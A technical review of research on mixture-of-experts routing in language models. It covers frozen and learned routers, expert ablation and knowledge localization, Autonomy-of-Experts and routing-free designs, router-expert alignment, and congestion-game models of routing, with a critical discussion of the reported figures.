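Training can still change which tokens go to which expert when the router is frozen. The scores are Wu, where W is the router's weight matrix and u is the token's vector. Freezing the router fixes W, but training the earlier layers still changes u. Suppose expert A's row in W is (1, 0), expert B's is (0, 1), and u for some token is (0.4, 0.6). B has the higher score. If more weight on A would reduce the loss, gradient descent can adjust the earlier layers until they produce (0.7, 0.5) for this token. A then has the higher score, although W has not changed.

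This adjustment leaves most of the vector free, because the hidden states in these models have 768 numbers and the router has only four rows. Chi and colleagues had treated the same pull of the router's rows on the hidden states as a cause of representation collapse, but when the router is frozen, this pull is how the model learns to route.

*Self-Routing* (Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli, 2026) removes the router's matrix altogether. Its models have eight experts per layer, two of them active, and use eight of the 768 numbers in the hidden state as the experts' scores. On Wikipedia text, perplexity was 27.4 with the last eight numbers and 26.5 with eight chosen at random, compared with 26.7 for a learned router and 27.0 for a frozen one. Drawing new random scores for every token raised perplexity to 34.6, slightly worse than the 33.6 of a dense model with half the feed-forward computation.

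Mohamud and colleagues plotted tokens from the trained model by the hidden-state numbers that served as expert scores, and tokens sent to different experts formed separate regions. Plots of other numbers from the same hidden states showed much less separation. The earlier layers had apparently learned to encode the routing decision in the numbers used as scores. The similar performance of frozen and learned routers is therefore weak evidence that any division of tokens will do, since both models learn a division. Hash routing is the stricter test because it chooses an expert based on which word the token is, and training cannot change that.

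### Equifinality of routing paths

Equifinality means reaching the same end state by different paths. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, apply the term to routing topology, the path a token takes through a layer's experts. In one version of their model, a token goes to 12 experts at once. In another, it goes to four, then the router scores the updated vector and picks four again, for a total of three rounds. Each of the eight layers has 1,024 experts, and each expert is a single neuron with about 2,000 weights, compared with 6.3 million per expert in OLMoE. Five versions, each trained from three random starts, ended with perplexities between 33.93 and 34.72. All five were statistically equivalent to within one perplexity point.

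One point is a wide margin here. A dense model with the same computation per token reached 34.49, in the middle of that range, so the test could not have distinguished the mixtures from a dense model. The kind of router made more difference than the path. The five versions use cosine routers, which compare the direction of a token's vector with a learned direction for each expert in a 64-dimensional space.

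| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Linear router, as in OLMoE | 32.76 |
| Cosine router enlarged to match the linear router's parameters | 33.14 |
| Cosine router, best run | 33.93 |
| Dense model with the same computation | 34.49 |
| Frozen random router | 35.03 |
| Fixed assignment by position | 36.04 |

The models with frozen and position-based routing both did worse than the dense model, so the mixture's whole advantage was lost, though Ternovtsii and Bilak describe the losses as graceful. The position result agrees with Roller and colleagues' findings. The frozen-router result is harder to reconcile with the earlier experiments, in which freezing did almost no harm. Picking 12 of 1,024 tiny experts may require more precision than picking two of four or eight large ones, but this is a guess, and the frozen result comes from a single run.

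Ternovtsii and Bilak compared two training runs that differed only in their random start. The experts' weights were no more similar across runs than chance would produce, but their effects did overlap. For each expert, they listed the 20 words that its output promotes most and looked for the closest list in the other run. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.13 to 0.15, or about five words in common. This is roughly five times chance, because the best match among 1,024 random lists would usually share at least one word, for a similarity of about 0.03. Ternovtsii and Bilak report 500 times chance because they use a baseline of 0.0003, the expected similarity of two random lists. A second run therefore develops some of the same skills, divided differently among the experts.

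### Experts with assigned tasks

Engineers can also impose a tidy division. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, built sentences from 50 types of fact in a public database, with 200 pairs of names for each type and five sentence patterns to put them in. One type of fact might be which language people speak in which country. They trained one-layer models with top-1 routing and added a term to the loss:

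L_router = −(1/N) Σ log p(x, eₓ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the batch, and p(x, eₓ) is the probability the router gives eₓ, the expert assigned to token x's type of fact. The term is zero only when the router gives the assigned expert probability 1 for every token.

With 20 types of fact and seven experts, both ordinary training and training with a balancing loss spread each type over many experts. Training with the added term sent each type mostly to one expert. Accuracy was similar under all three objectives, though slightly higher for assigned tasks when there were more experts. Dividing the types more cleanly therefore had little effect on accuracy, much like the division by language.

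Nandakumar and colleagues also proved that a one-layer model can solve such a problem with one expert per type of fact. Attention separates the sentence pattern from the name, the router responds only to the pattern, and the chosen expert looks up the name. The expert needs at most L·T + N neurons, where L is the length of the longest pattern, T is the number of patterns and N here is the maximum number of facts. Five patterns of up to 20 tokens and 200 facts would need at most 300 neurons. The proof shows that such weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them. In the experiments, training found a clear division only once the loss penalized the lack of one.

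### Removing seven of eight experts

Removing experts from a finished model tests what it depends on after training, because the remaining experts have no time to adapt, as they do when the router is changed during training. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed experts from OLMoE for one token and one layer at a time. They set the outputs of the active experts with the highest router weights to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.

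They measured the damage in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms and equal to about 1.44 bits. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss is −ln p nats, and an increase of x nats multiplies that probability by e⁻ˣ. The table gives the average increase in loss over 500 tokens from Wikipedia articles. OLMoE's layers are numbered 0 to 15.

| Layer | One expert removed | Seven of eight removed |
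|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.431 |

In the tested layers up to layer 9, removing seven experts raised the loss by at most 0.083 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 8 percent. In layer 15 it raised the loss by 0.431 nats, lowering that probability by about 35 percent. Removing just one expert from layer 15 raised the loss as much as removing seven from layer 9.

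The effect varied widely between tokens, which these averages don't show. Even in layer 15, the median increase was below 0.02 nats, so the model predicted at least half the tokens almost as well without the seven experts. For the worst-affected 5 percent, the increase was at least 2.63 nats, which leaves the correct token with about 7 percent of its former probability or less. In layer 9, the correct token lost at least half its probability in the worst-affected 5 percent of cases. An expert can therefore matter a great deal for a few tokens and have almost no effect on the average.

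Engmann and colleagues also tested whether routing statistics reveal which experts matter. At each of 200 tokens, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on some statistic, such as its share of all tokens, and then the one that ranked lowest. They tried four statistics in five layers of each of three models. The high-ranking expert did not matter reliably more than the low-ranking one in any of the 60 combinations. A test on 200 tokens could have missed modest effects, but the result is a reason not to assume that the "standing committee" of Wang, Xu and colleagues is important, because they identified its members by their routing weight.

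### Why a removal can be harmless

Engmann and colleagues attribute the small losses in the earlier layers to redundancy. That is one of several possible explanations, and each predicts a different result in further tests.

| Explanation | What happens after the removal | Test that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant knowledge | The remaining expert supplies the same information | Removing the eighth expert as well causes a large loss |
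| Small contribution | The sum changes too little to affect the prediction | Removing all eight costs little, even with later layers' outputs held at their original values |
| Repair by later layers | Later layers respond to the change and make up for it | The loss grows when later layers' outputs are held at their original values |

The audit stopped at seven experts and let the later layers respond, so its results cannot distinguish between them. They do provide some evidence that the contributions are small. Removing one expert shifted the running hidden state by an average distance of 0.0041 in layer 0 and 0.1697 in layer 15, about 41 times as far. The hidden state usually grows with depth, so the difference relative to its size is probably smaller.

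Engmann and colleagues found that in OLMoE, the size of an expert's shift was clearly related to its effect on the model's output only in layer 15. Repair would also explain this pattern, because layer 15 is the last layer and no later layer can compensate for changes there. In Qwen1.5-MoE, an older and deeper model, the relation was already present in layer 6, the second of the five layers they analysed. OLMoE's later layers may therefore compensate for changes made earlier, but a comparison of two models cannot identify the cause.

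The measurement may also miss some of the harm. Engmann and colleagues recorded the loss only at the token where they removed the experts, but attention passes that token's hidden state to later tokens. An early-layer expert that prepares information for use ten words later would look dispensable in this test.

### Finding the experts behind a fact

A test for exclusive knowledge should give other experts the chance to step in. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, do this with individual facts. They exploit the fact that a model often answers a question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. If certain experts receive more weight in the successful languages, those experts may be needed to recall the fact. The procedure has four steps:

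1. Ask the same question in 12 to 42 languages, sort the answers into right and wrong, and record each expert's average routing weight for each language.
2. Exclude the first and last few layers, which mostly handle the surface of language, and the roughly 5 percent of experts that receive high weight on many different questions. Subtract each expert's usual weight in each language.
3. Keep the experts whose weights are significantly higher when the answer is right, provided the difference is large enough, up to a limit of 25 per question.
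4. Disable all of them together and ask the question again in every language.

Bandarkar and colleagues disable an expert by lowering its score to the minimum in its layer. The router then picks the next-best expert, and the weights of the active experts still sum to 1, whereas in the audit they summed to less than 1.

| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for which the method found experts | 381 | 325 |
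| Average number of experts disabled | 20.4 of 5,760 | 16.7 of 6,144 |
| Right answers that became wrong | 48.0 percent | 35.5 percent |
| Wrong answers that became right | 3.9 percent | 3.4 percent |
| Difference | 44.1 points | 32.0 points |
| Difference with randomly chosen experts | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Difference with experts found for another question | 3.5 points | 3.6 points |

Bandarkar and colleagues call wrong answers that became right "spurious gains" and subtract them so that random disruption does not count as success. The first percentage is a share of right answers and the second is a share of wrong ones, so the difference between them is not a net loss of accuracy.

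Disabling the experts found for one question had little effect on another, so they do not seem to serve factual questions in general. However, neither control accounts for how active the experts are. The method selects experts that receive extra weight when the model answers the question correctly, whereas most randomly chosen experts are idle on any one token. Disabling the selected experts therefore disrupts more of the computation, whatever they contain. A stricter control would disable experts that are equally active on the question but receive the same weight for right and wrong answers.

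The results are also consistent with some redundancy among experts. More than half of the right answers remained correct, and only 18 percent of the questions in GLM-4.5-Air became unanswerable in every language. The spurious gains were somewhat more frequent than the roughly 2 percent of answers that change between ordinary runs, so a model can sometimes reach the right answer by a route it had not used before. Disabling experts was much less effective for facts that the model knew in more than 80 percent of the languages. The method cannot test facts the model knows in every language, so its success rate applies to relatively fragile knowledge.

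### Single experts and groups

Most of the experts that Bandarkar and colleagues found for a question were unique to that question, and they were spread over many layers. This is the best evidence so far that some knowledge depends on particular experts, since the model failed even with substitutes in place. But they disabled each group of about 20 experts all at once, so the fact might depend on one member or on all of them. They also caution that an expert may be needed to retrieve a fact without storing it. An expert that recognizes a question about prehistory could be as necessary as one that supplies the answer. When they raised the selected experts' scores in languages where the model had failed, its answers did not improve, so the experts apparently depend on information from earlier layers.

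In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of blocking specific experts. For each type of fact, they found the 100 neurons that most raised the probability of the right answer and ranked experts by how many of these neurons they contained. They then blocked the top 1, 5 or 10 experts and measured mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position in the model's list of likely next words. A perfect score is 1.

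| Type of fact, in OLMoE | No experts blocked | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Language of a country | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Birthplace suggested by a name | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Colour of the inside of a fruit | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The abstract reports a 76 percent drop for OLMoE, but the fall for capitals is from 1.00 to 0.76, or 24 percent. Blocking the top expert had little effect for most types of fact. The exception was fruit colours, where blocking one expert in layer 12 caused a fall from 0.76 to 0.60. That expert was not among the top five for any other type of fact in the table. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to finding exclusive knowledge in a single expert, although Li and colleagues give no margin of error. By contrast, one expert in layer 13 was among the top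 five for capitals, languages and birthplaces, so it probably contributes something more general than any of those subjects.

The large losses in the audit of layer 15 show that some tokens need more than the one remaining expert. They do not establish exclusive knowledge, because Engmann and colleagues did not let any of the 56 idle experts fill the gap. The small losses in earlier layers do not rule out exclusive knowledge either, since they are averages and the damage may appear at later tokens. The router experiments show that experts need lasting assignments to become usefully different, but this does not settle the question, because an expert can differ from the others without being irreplaceable.

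Blocking an expert produces the same output as if the expert had withheld its contribution, so these losses indicate how much withholding would harm the model. When two experts store the same fact, losing one does no harm, but losing both does. Similarly, two people with the same information in a negotiation couldn't demand much for their cooperation unless they acted together. In the model, however, the researcher withholds the contribution, not the expert.

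## Autonomy-of-Experts: whether the router knows what its experts can do

A skill stored in one expert helps only if the router sends the right tokens there. The router scores experts without running them or using their weights, so its scores don't measure how well each expert would process a token. For this reason, an expert's skill resembles a player's type.

Training gives the router only partial information about what its experts can do, because it never tests the experts that the router rejects. *Autonomy-of-Experts Models* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares routing to making predictions without labels and describes two ways a wrong choice does damage. The selected expert may adapt to tokens that don't suit it and get worse at what it already does well, or the router may need many training steps to find a better expert by trial and error.

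### Ranking experts by activation norm

Autonomy-of-Experts removes the router and ranks experts by the size of their own intermediate results. The experts in most recent models compute

E(u) = O (SiLU(Gu) ⊙ Pu)

where G, P and O are matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed interpreting such a network as a memory. The intermediate numbers measure how well the input matches stored patterns, and O converts each match into part of the output. On this interpretation, large intermediate numbers indicate that the expert has stored something relevant to the token. Lv, Xie and colleagues call this an analogy, since nothing in ordinary training forces the numbers to play that role.

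The first test of the idea used two pretrained models, Mixtral 8×7B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, with their routers removed. Every expert ran up to an intermediate point, and only those with the largest activation norms completed their computation. A vector's norm is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The table gives accuracy on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, for the best of five measuring points.

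| | Mixtral, MMLU | Mixtral, ARC | Phi-3.5, MMLU | Phi-3.5, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original router | 70.4 | 62.1 | 78.2 | 67.4 |
| Largest norms | 66.7 | 58.8 | 38.0 | 47.5 |

Guessing would give about 25 percent on MMLU, so Phi-3.5 lost three quarters of its margin over guessing, while Mixtral kept most of its accuracy. The study reports no run with randomly chosen experts, which would show how much of the remaining accuracy is due to the norms. A partial substitute is a comparison at one measuring point in Mixtral, where ranking by the sum of absolute values instead of the length lowered MMLU accuracy from 62 to 40 percent. The choice of experts therefore matters in Mixtral, and the norm carries some information about which ones to choose.

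The best measuring point differed between models and tests, so Lv, Xie and colleagues trained new models in which one fixed point serves this purpose from the start. They split each expert's matrix G into two smaller matrices, D and U, so that Gu becomes U(Du). In their best small model, D reduces the token's 768 numbers to 256. The layer processes a token as follows:

1. Every expert i computes Dᵢu, and the layer stores the result.
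2. The layer computes the norm ‖Dᵢu‖ for each expert.
3. It selects the two experts with the largest norms out of eight.
4. A softmax over those two norms gives the output weights.
5. The selected experts finish their computation from the stored results, and the others stop.

Suppose there are three experts and D returns only two numbers. For some token, expert A returns (3, 4), B returns (1, 2) and C returns (4, 1). The norms are 5, 2.24 and 4.12, so A and C finish their computation, with weights of 71 and 29 percent.

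### Small gains and a growing cost

The small models have 732 million parameters, of which 247 million are active for each token. Lv, Xie and colleagues trained them on 100 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy over eight tests. The best model with a standard router scored 43.71 percent, and the eight versions of Autonomy-of-Experts scored between 43.77 and 44.46 percent. Splitting G in a standard model, or giving its router as many parameters as Autonomy-of-Experts uses for selection, made almost no difference to accuracy, so neither change explains the gain.

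The gain is hard to interpret. The best version scored 0.78 points higher on average than a standard model that also uses a balancing loss, but nearly three quarters of this gain came from two tests whose questions have only two possible answers. The standard model scored 51.3 and 51.8 percent on those tests, barely better than guessing. The training loss is better evidence. It was lower than the standard model's for every version except the one with the smallest D, which roughly matched it. In a larger pair of models with 4 billion parameters, the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a text, rose from 35.8 to 36.8 percent.

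The extra time and memory depend on how many experts start a computation they don't finish. With eight experts, the best version processed 93 percent as many tokens per second as the standard model and used 13 percent more memory. Lv, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, later trained a version with 64 experts, of which eight finish. It took 1.6 times as many training hours and 1.3 times as much memory as a standard model. They could not train a version with 256 experts because it required too many computing resources.

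### Experts without a ranking

Autonomy-of-Experts still compares experts with one another and selects a fixed number of them. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts*, removed the comparison. Each expert has a learned bias bᵢ, and its output weight is

max(‖Dᵢu‖ − bᵢ, 0)

The expert runs if this weight reaches a threshold θ shared by all experts. In the example, with a bias of 2 for each expert and a threshold of 1, A and C would run, with weights of 3 and 2.12. For another token, all three experts might run, or none.

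Without a fixed number of active experts, training needs another way to limit computation. Liu and colleagues add a loss that penalizes uneven use of experts and uneven numbers of experts per token. They raise its weight when too many experts run and lower it when too few do. Their method therefore still balances the load, although they write in the abstract that it eliminates load balancing.

They compared models of three sizes trained on the same web text, with nearly equal computation per token:

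| Parameters in the standard model | Perplexity, standard router | Perplexity, routing-free |
|---|---|---|
| 92 million | 31.22 | 28.33 |
| 290 million | 25.00 | 22.08 |
| 808 million | 24.58 | 19.97 |

The advantage is large, but it may not come from better knowledge of the experts' abilities. When Liu and colleagues required the same share of active experts in every layer of the smallest model, perplexity rose from 28.74 to 39.44, far worse than with a standard router. Much of the benefit thus seems to come from letting some layers use more experts than others. ReMoE, an earlier method that keeps the router but lets the number of active experts vary, reached 29.60, slightly better than the 30.00 of Autonomy-of-Experts. The standard model also barely improved between the two larger sizes, so the last row of the table may exaggerate the difference.

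On nine other tests the average gain was 0.77 points. This gain is statistically significant only when all three model sizes are pooled (one-sided p = 0.037), and pooling treats repeated uses of the same nine tests as independent. Scores on these tests also depend only weakly on the choice of experts. When Liu and colleagues changed the threshold in the smallest model to cut the share of active experts from 100 to 4 percent, the average score changed by less than two points.

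### Using router rows as test inputs

Lv, Ma and colleagues kept the router and added a training loss that compares it with the experts. The router tends to send an expert tokens whose vectors point along that expert's row of W, so the row can stand in for those tokens. At each training step, the program multiplies every row by a little random noise, passes the result through every expert's matrix G, and records the norm of each output. A layer with 64 experts needs 64 × 64 = 4,096 norms, regardless of the number of tokens in the batch.

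For two experts, the norms might be:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Router row for A | 5 | 4 |
| Router row for B | 6 | 7 |

The loss imposes two conditions. Each row should produce a larger norm in its own expert than in any other, which holds here because 5 exceeds 4 and 7 exceeds 6. Each expert should also have a larger norm for its own row than for any other. Expert A violates this condition because its norm is 6 for B's row and only 5 for its own, so the loss penalizes the difference of 1. A parameter α makes the conditions stricter by requiring the other norms to stay below a fraction of the matching one.

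The loss added 0.2 to 0.8 percent overhead to training and none to running the finished model. In models with 3 billion parameters, average accuracy was higher than a standard model's but lower than that of Autonomy-of-Experts. In models with 15 billion parameters and 256 experts, accuracy rose from 42.0 to 44.2 percent on AGI-Eval, a collection of human entrance exams; from 47.2 to 49.1 percent on TriviaQA's trivia questions; and from 25.7 to 26.1 percent on MATH's mathematics problems.

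Stricter conditions made the experts more distinct but did not always improve results. With 64 experts, the best α was 1, the loosest setting tested; with 256, it was 0.5. Lv, Ma and colleagues suggest that when there are fewer experts, each must remain general enough for the router to find a good combination for every token. Removing the noise made the results much worse, apparently because experts then fitted the row rather than the tokens it represents.

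### Shared training history

All three methods assume that an ordinary router is poorly informed about its experts. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, argue that ordinary training already aligns the two. The score of expert i is wᵢ·u, where wᵢ is its router row, so the gradient for wᵢ is some number times u. Each row of the expert's matrices G and P also affects the result only through its dot product with u, so its gradient is another number times the same u. Under plain gradient descent, after many tokens,

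- router row = starting value + Σ aₜuₜ
- row of the expert's input matrix = starting value + Σ bₜuₜ

where both sums run over the tokens that the router sent to this expert.

The shared history makes alignment possible but doesn't guarantee it, because aₜ and bₜ can differ. Suppose there are two tokens, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the starting values are ignored. If a is 2 for the first token and 1 for the second, and b is 1 for the first and 2 for the second, the rows are (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a cosine of 0.8. If the second b is −2 instead, the cosine is zero. Ahrac and colleagues raise a similar caveat about AdamW, a common optimizer that rescales each entry of an update separately.

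The argument also assumes that the softmax covers only the selected experts. In the Switch Transformer and OLMoE, it covers all experts, so every token also updates the router's rows for the rejected experts, even though those experts never process the token.

To test the prediction, Ahrac and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia titles through OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Among selected experts, those with higher router scores tended to have larger norms for both Gu and Pu. They then compared selected with rejected experts on the same tokens, which tests more directly whether choosing experts by norm would match the router's choices. The table gives the average difference in standard deviations and the number of layers in which it was positive.

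| | Gu | Pu |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.471 (16 of 16) | +0.292 (16 of 16) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.166 (48 of 48) | −0.014 (13 of 48) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.008 (22 of 40) | +0.281 (39 of 40) |

The router and the norm of Gu partly agree in OLMoE and hardly at all in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Either DeepSeek's router often picks the wrong experts or the norm of Gu is a poor measure of ability in that model. We cannot tell which from this comparison, because it includes no independent measure of how well the rejected experts would have done. In OLMoE, the router's scores and the norms were already correlated after 5,000 training steps. The correlation began to decline after 20,000 steps but stayed positive.

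Another experiment tested whether experts use the direction that the router responds to. In one OLMoE layer at a time, Ahrac and colleagues left the router's choices unchanged but removed the part of each selected expert's input that lay along its router row. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical direction from a set of 32 perpendicular ones taken from the expert's own weights. Selection may explain part of the difference, since a token with a high score tends to have a large component along the router row, and removing that component changes the input more.

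### Similar rows under a balancing loss

The Switch balancing loss depends on every expert's probability for every token, so each token's gradient adds some multiple of its hidden state u to every row of the router, including the rows of experts that don't process it. Hidden states don't average to zero, so the rows can pick up a common component. Ahrac and colleagues argue that this breaks the link between a row and its own expert's tokens.

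They trained two models with a billion parameters from the same starting weights on about 50 billion tokens, one with a load bias and one with the Switch loss. With the load bias, the average cosine between router rows was 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 in the three layers they examined. With the Switch loss it was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57, nearly three times as high overall. The second model also had a loss against large router scores, the third term in OLMoE's objective. That loss also adds a multiple of u to every row, so balancing may not account for the whole effect.

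Router rows can become more similar without the router losing information. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of zero. Adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose cosine is 0.8. This changes both scores by the same amount for any token, so the routing stays the same. Ahrac and colleagues warn that the differences between scores shrink relative to the common component, but a router loses information only if the differences themselves become less useful.

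Other evidence suggests the damage is limited. OLMoE was trained with both losses, yet it shows the clearest difference between selected and rejected experts of the three models. The baseline that Lv, Ma and colleagues trained with a balancing loss had an average absolute cosine of only 0.15, so high similarity is not inevitable. In the billion-parameter models, the training perplexity was 15.09 with the Switch loss and 15.01 with the load bias. Balancing can clearly make the rows more alike, but there is only weak evidence that it leaves the router with less information about its experts.

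### A router made of averages

If a router row mainly summarizes the tokens its expert has processed, an explicit summary should work almost as well. Ahrac and colleagues replaced each row with a running average of the hidden states sent to that expert. The layer scores each expert by how closely its average matches the direction of a new token's hidden state, adds a load bias, and sends the token to the highest-scoring experts. This router has no trained weights and receives no gradient.

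| Router | Training perplexity | Excess load of the busiest expert |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with Switch loss | 15.09 | 53 percent |
| Learned, with load bias | 15.01 | 8 percent |
| Running averages, with load bias | 15.40 | 4 percent |

The averages contain no direct evidence about any expert's performance, yet perplexity was only 2.6 percent higher than with the best learned router. This may be because experts become good at what they repeatedly process, so a record of past assignments also predicts ability. That explanation fits the earlier finding that keeping assignments stable matters more than which assignments are chosen.

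The prediction is least reliable for unusual tokens. Compared with the learned router, the averages raised the loss by 0.061 nats on the rarest tenth of the words to be predicted and made no difference on the most frequent ones. The model runs six routed experts per token, and the increase was 2.7 times as large when the sixth- and seventh-ranked experts had nearly equal scores as when the cutoff was clear. These results come from one model size, but they suggest that a router's lack of information about its experts raises the loss most for rare words and close choices between experts.

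### Recovering one expert from the mixture's output

An outside observer has less information than the router. In *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked when an observer who sees only a mixture's inputs and outputs can work out what each expert computes. In their model, the number of experts is known, and each output is a single number equal to one active expert's prediction plus noise of known variance. That expert is drawn at random according to the router's weights.

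Similar experts are hard to separate because errors in estimating their predictions can cancel. Suppose two equally likely experts predict 1.0 and 1.2, and the noise has a variance of 1. The outputs then have a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 1.01. If the experts predicted 0.9 and 1.3 instead, the mean would be the same and the variance would be 1.04. An observer needs many outputs to tell these cases apart, even though each expert's prediction changes by 0.1.

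Let Δ be the smallest average difference between any two experts' functions, K the number of active experts and n the number of observations. For K of at least 2, and under further conditions on how the experts' predictions are arranged, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered functions is at most of the order

Δ^−(2K−2) · √(log n / n)

in the regions where those experts are active. When Δ is halved, the bound grows by a factor of 4 for K = 2 and by a factor of 2¹⁴, or 16,384, for K = 8. Making up for a factor of 4 takes roughly 16 times as many observations. These are upper bounds, and whether another method could do much better remains open.

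With top-1 routing, the dependence on Δ disappears. Only one expert produces each output, so an observer can learn the function that the layer applies to each input even if two experts are identical. But the outputs don't show what an expert would do with inputs it never runs on, such as medical text that the router always sends to other experts.

OLMoE adds up its experts' weighted outputs instead of drawing one expert at random, so the theory doesn't directly apply to it. Engineers also don't need to infer an expert's function from the output, because they have the weights and can run any expert on any token. Information about an expert's ability is therefore unavailable to the router when it selects experts and to outside observers, but anyone who can run the experts can obtain it.

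### Report or measurement

In Autonomy-of-Experts, every expert computes at least Dᵢu for every token, so selection no longer relies on a separate component that has never used the experts' weights. Lv, Xie and colleagues describe the norm of Dᵢu as a sign that an expert is "aware of its own capacity" to process a token. Dᵢ and u completely determine this norm, so it is a measurement, unlike a player's report of an ability, which could be false.

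The norm may not measure an expert's ability. The only expert weights that affect it are those in D, which make up less than 3 percent of the expert's weights in the best small model. The norm can also change when the expert's function doesn't. Doubling every number in B's matrix D and halving every number in its matrix U leaves B's function unchanged. But in the earlier example, this raises B's norm from 2.24 to 4.47, so B replaces C even though neither expert's ability has changed.

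Training could favour such an inflated norm. When a selected expert's output lowers the loss, gradient descent tends to raise the expert's norm, even if a rejected expert would have lowered the loss more. The selected expert then gets more tokens and more training, as in router collapse. Lv, Xie and colleagues considered this risk and tracked the average norms during training. Without a balancing loss, some experts in the middle and upper layers had much smaller norms at first, but the norms within each layer later converged. A balancing loss removed the differences sooner. Similar averages rule out an expert that dominates on all tokens, but an expert's norm could still be too high on particular kinds of text.

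A toy experiment in the same study shows that an expert can have a high norm on inputs it has not learned to classify. Lv, Xie and colleagues trained two experts to separate two classes of vectors with opposite means. One expert took over both classes, and its norms grew while the other stayed idle. They interpret this as the expert recognizing that it can do the whole task. However, the norm is the same for u and −u, so opposite classes naturally go to the same expert, whereas a linear router's scores change sign and tend to separate them. When they added a third class centred on zero, the idle expert had the larger norm and received all of it, although it had not learned to classify anything. It learned to do so only afterwards, by training on those inputs.

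The coupling loss has a similar loophole, since halving every norm in its table would halve the penalty without changing which expert responds most strongly to which row. Lv, Ma and colleagues checked for this and report that the loss fell through real coupling rather than through changes in the size of the norms.

An inflated norm would be a calibration error, since the expert gains nothing from the extra tokens. If experts belonged to different companies that were paid for each token, an owner could double D and halve U before handing over the expert. The norm would then work like a bid, and the layer would need rules that made truthful bidding worthwhile.

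## Congestion games and auctions: who the players in routing would be

Several researchers have modeled routing as a game with payoffs, which experts in ordinary models lack. In a congestion game, the players receiving the payoffs are tokens that compete for uncrowded experts, while in an auction they are experts that compete for data. The theorems behind these models describe rational players, so they apply to a trained network only if some part of it has a payoff and a choice.

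### Tokens as drivers and experts as roads

A congestion game describes players who share resources that get worse as more players use them. Drivers choosing between two roads are the usual example, since every car slows the others down. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973. Mouzouni (2026), in *Three Phases of Expert Routing*, applies them to mixture-of-experts models, with tokens as the drivers and experts as the roads. A token that goes to expert i has the cost

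−qᵢ + γμᵢ

where qᵢ is the expert's quality, μᵢ is its load and γ, the congestion coefficient, sets how much a token loses by sharing an expert with others.

If tokens minimized only this cost, each would go to the cheapest expert. Mouzouni instead lets a token choose expert i with probability πᵢ and adds the term λ Σ πᵢ log πᵢ, which is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. The number λ is a temperature, and a higher one spreads the choice more evenly. At the token's best choice, moving a little probability from one expert to another cannot lower the total, so

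−qᵢ + γμᵢ + λ(1 + log πᵢ)

must have the same value for every expert. Solving for πᵢ shows that it is proportional to exp((qᵢ − γμᵢ)/λ). A single token is too small to change the loads, and all tokens solve the same problem, so the share of tokens at expert i equals πᵢ. The equilibrium condition is therefore

μᵢ ∝ exp((qᵢ − γμᵢ)/λ)

Economists call this a mean-field game, because each player responds to the average behaviour of a very large crowd.

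Suppose expert A has quality 1, expert B has quality 0, and the temperature is 1. The condition becomes

log(μ_A/μ_B) = 1 − γ(μ_A − μ_B)

Without congestion, γ is 0 and the ratio of the loads is e, or about 2.72, so A gets 73 percent of the tokens and B gets 27. At γ = 4, the shares are about 58 and 42 percent. The gap between the loads is then 0.166, so congestion reduces A's advantage by 0.66, from 1 to 0.34. Since e^0.34 is about 1.4, A gets about 1.4 times as many tokens as B.

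### One function that all the tokens minimize

This game has a potential function, a single formula whose minimum is the equilibrium:

Ψ = Σ (−qᵢμᵢ + (γ/2)μᵢ² + λμᵢ log μᵢ)

The derivative of Ψ with respect to μᵢ is the expression that must be equal for all experts, so a program can find the equilibrium by minimizing Ψ, without simulating any players. Mouzouni proves that Ψ is strictly convex, so there is exactly one equilibrium. He also proves that every expert has a positive load in it. Router collapse cannot occur here because the qualities are fixed, whereas in Kiselev's model an expert's score rises each time it is selected.

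The potential differs from the tokens' total cost because the congestion costs of all tokens add up to γμᵢ² for each expert, twice the term in Ψ. This difference arises because a token's own cost of joining expert A does not include the crowding it adds for the others. At γ = 4, minimizing the total cost would give A 55 percent of the tokens, compared with 58 percent in equilibrium. In this example, the total cost in equilibrium is less than 1 percent above the minimum.

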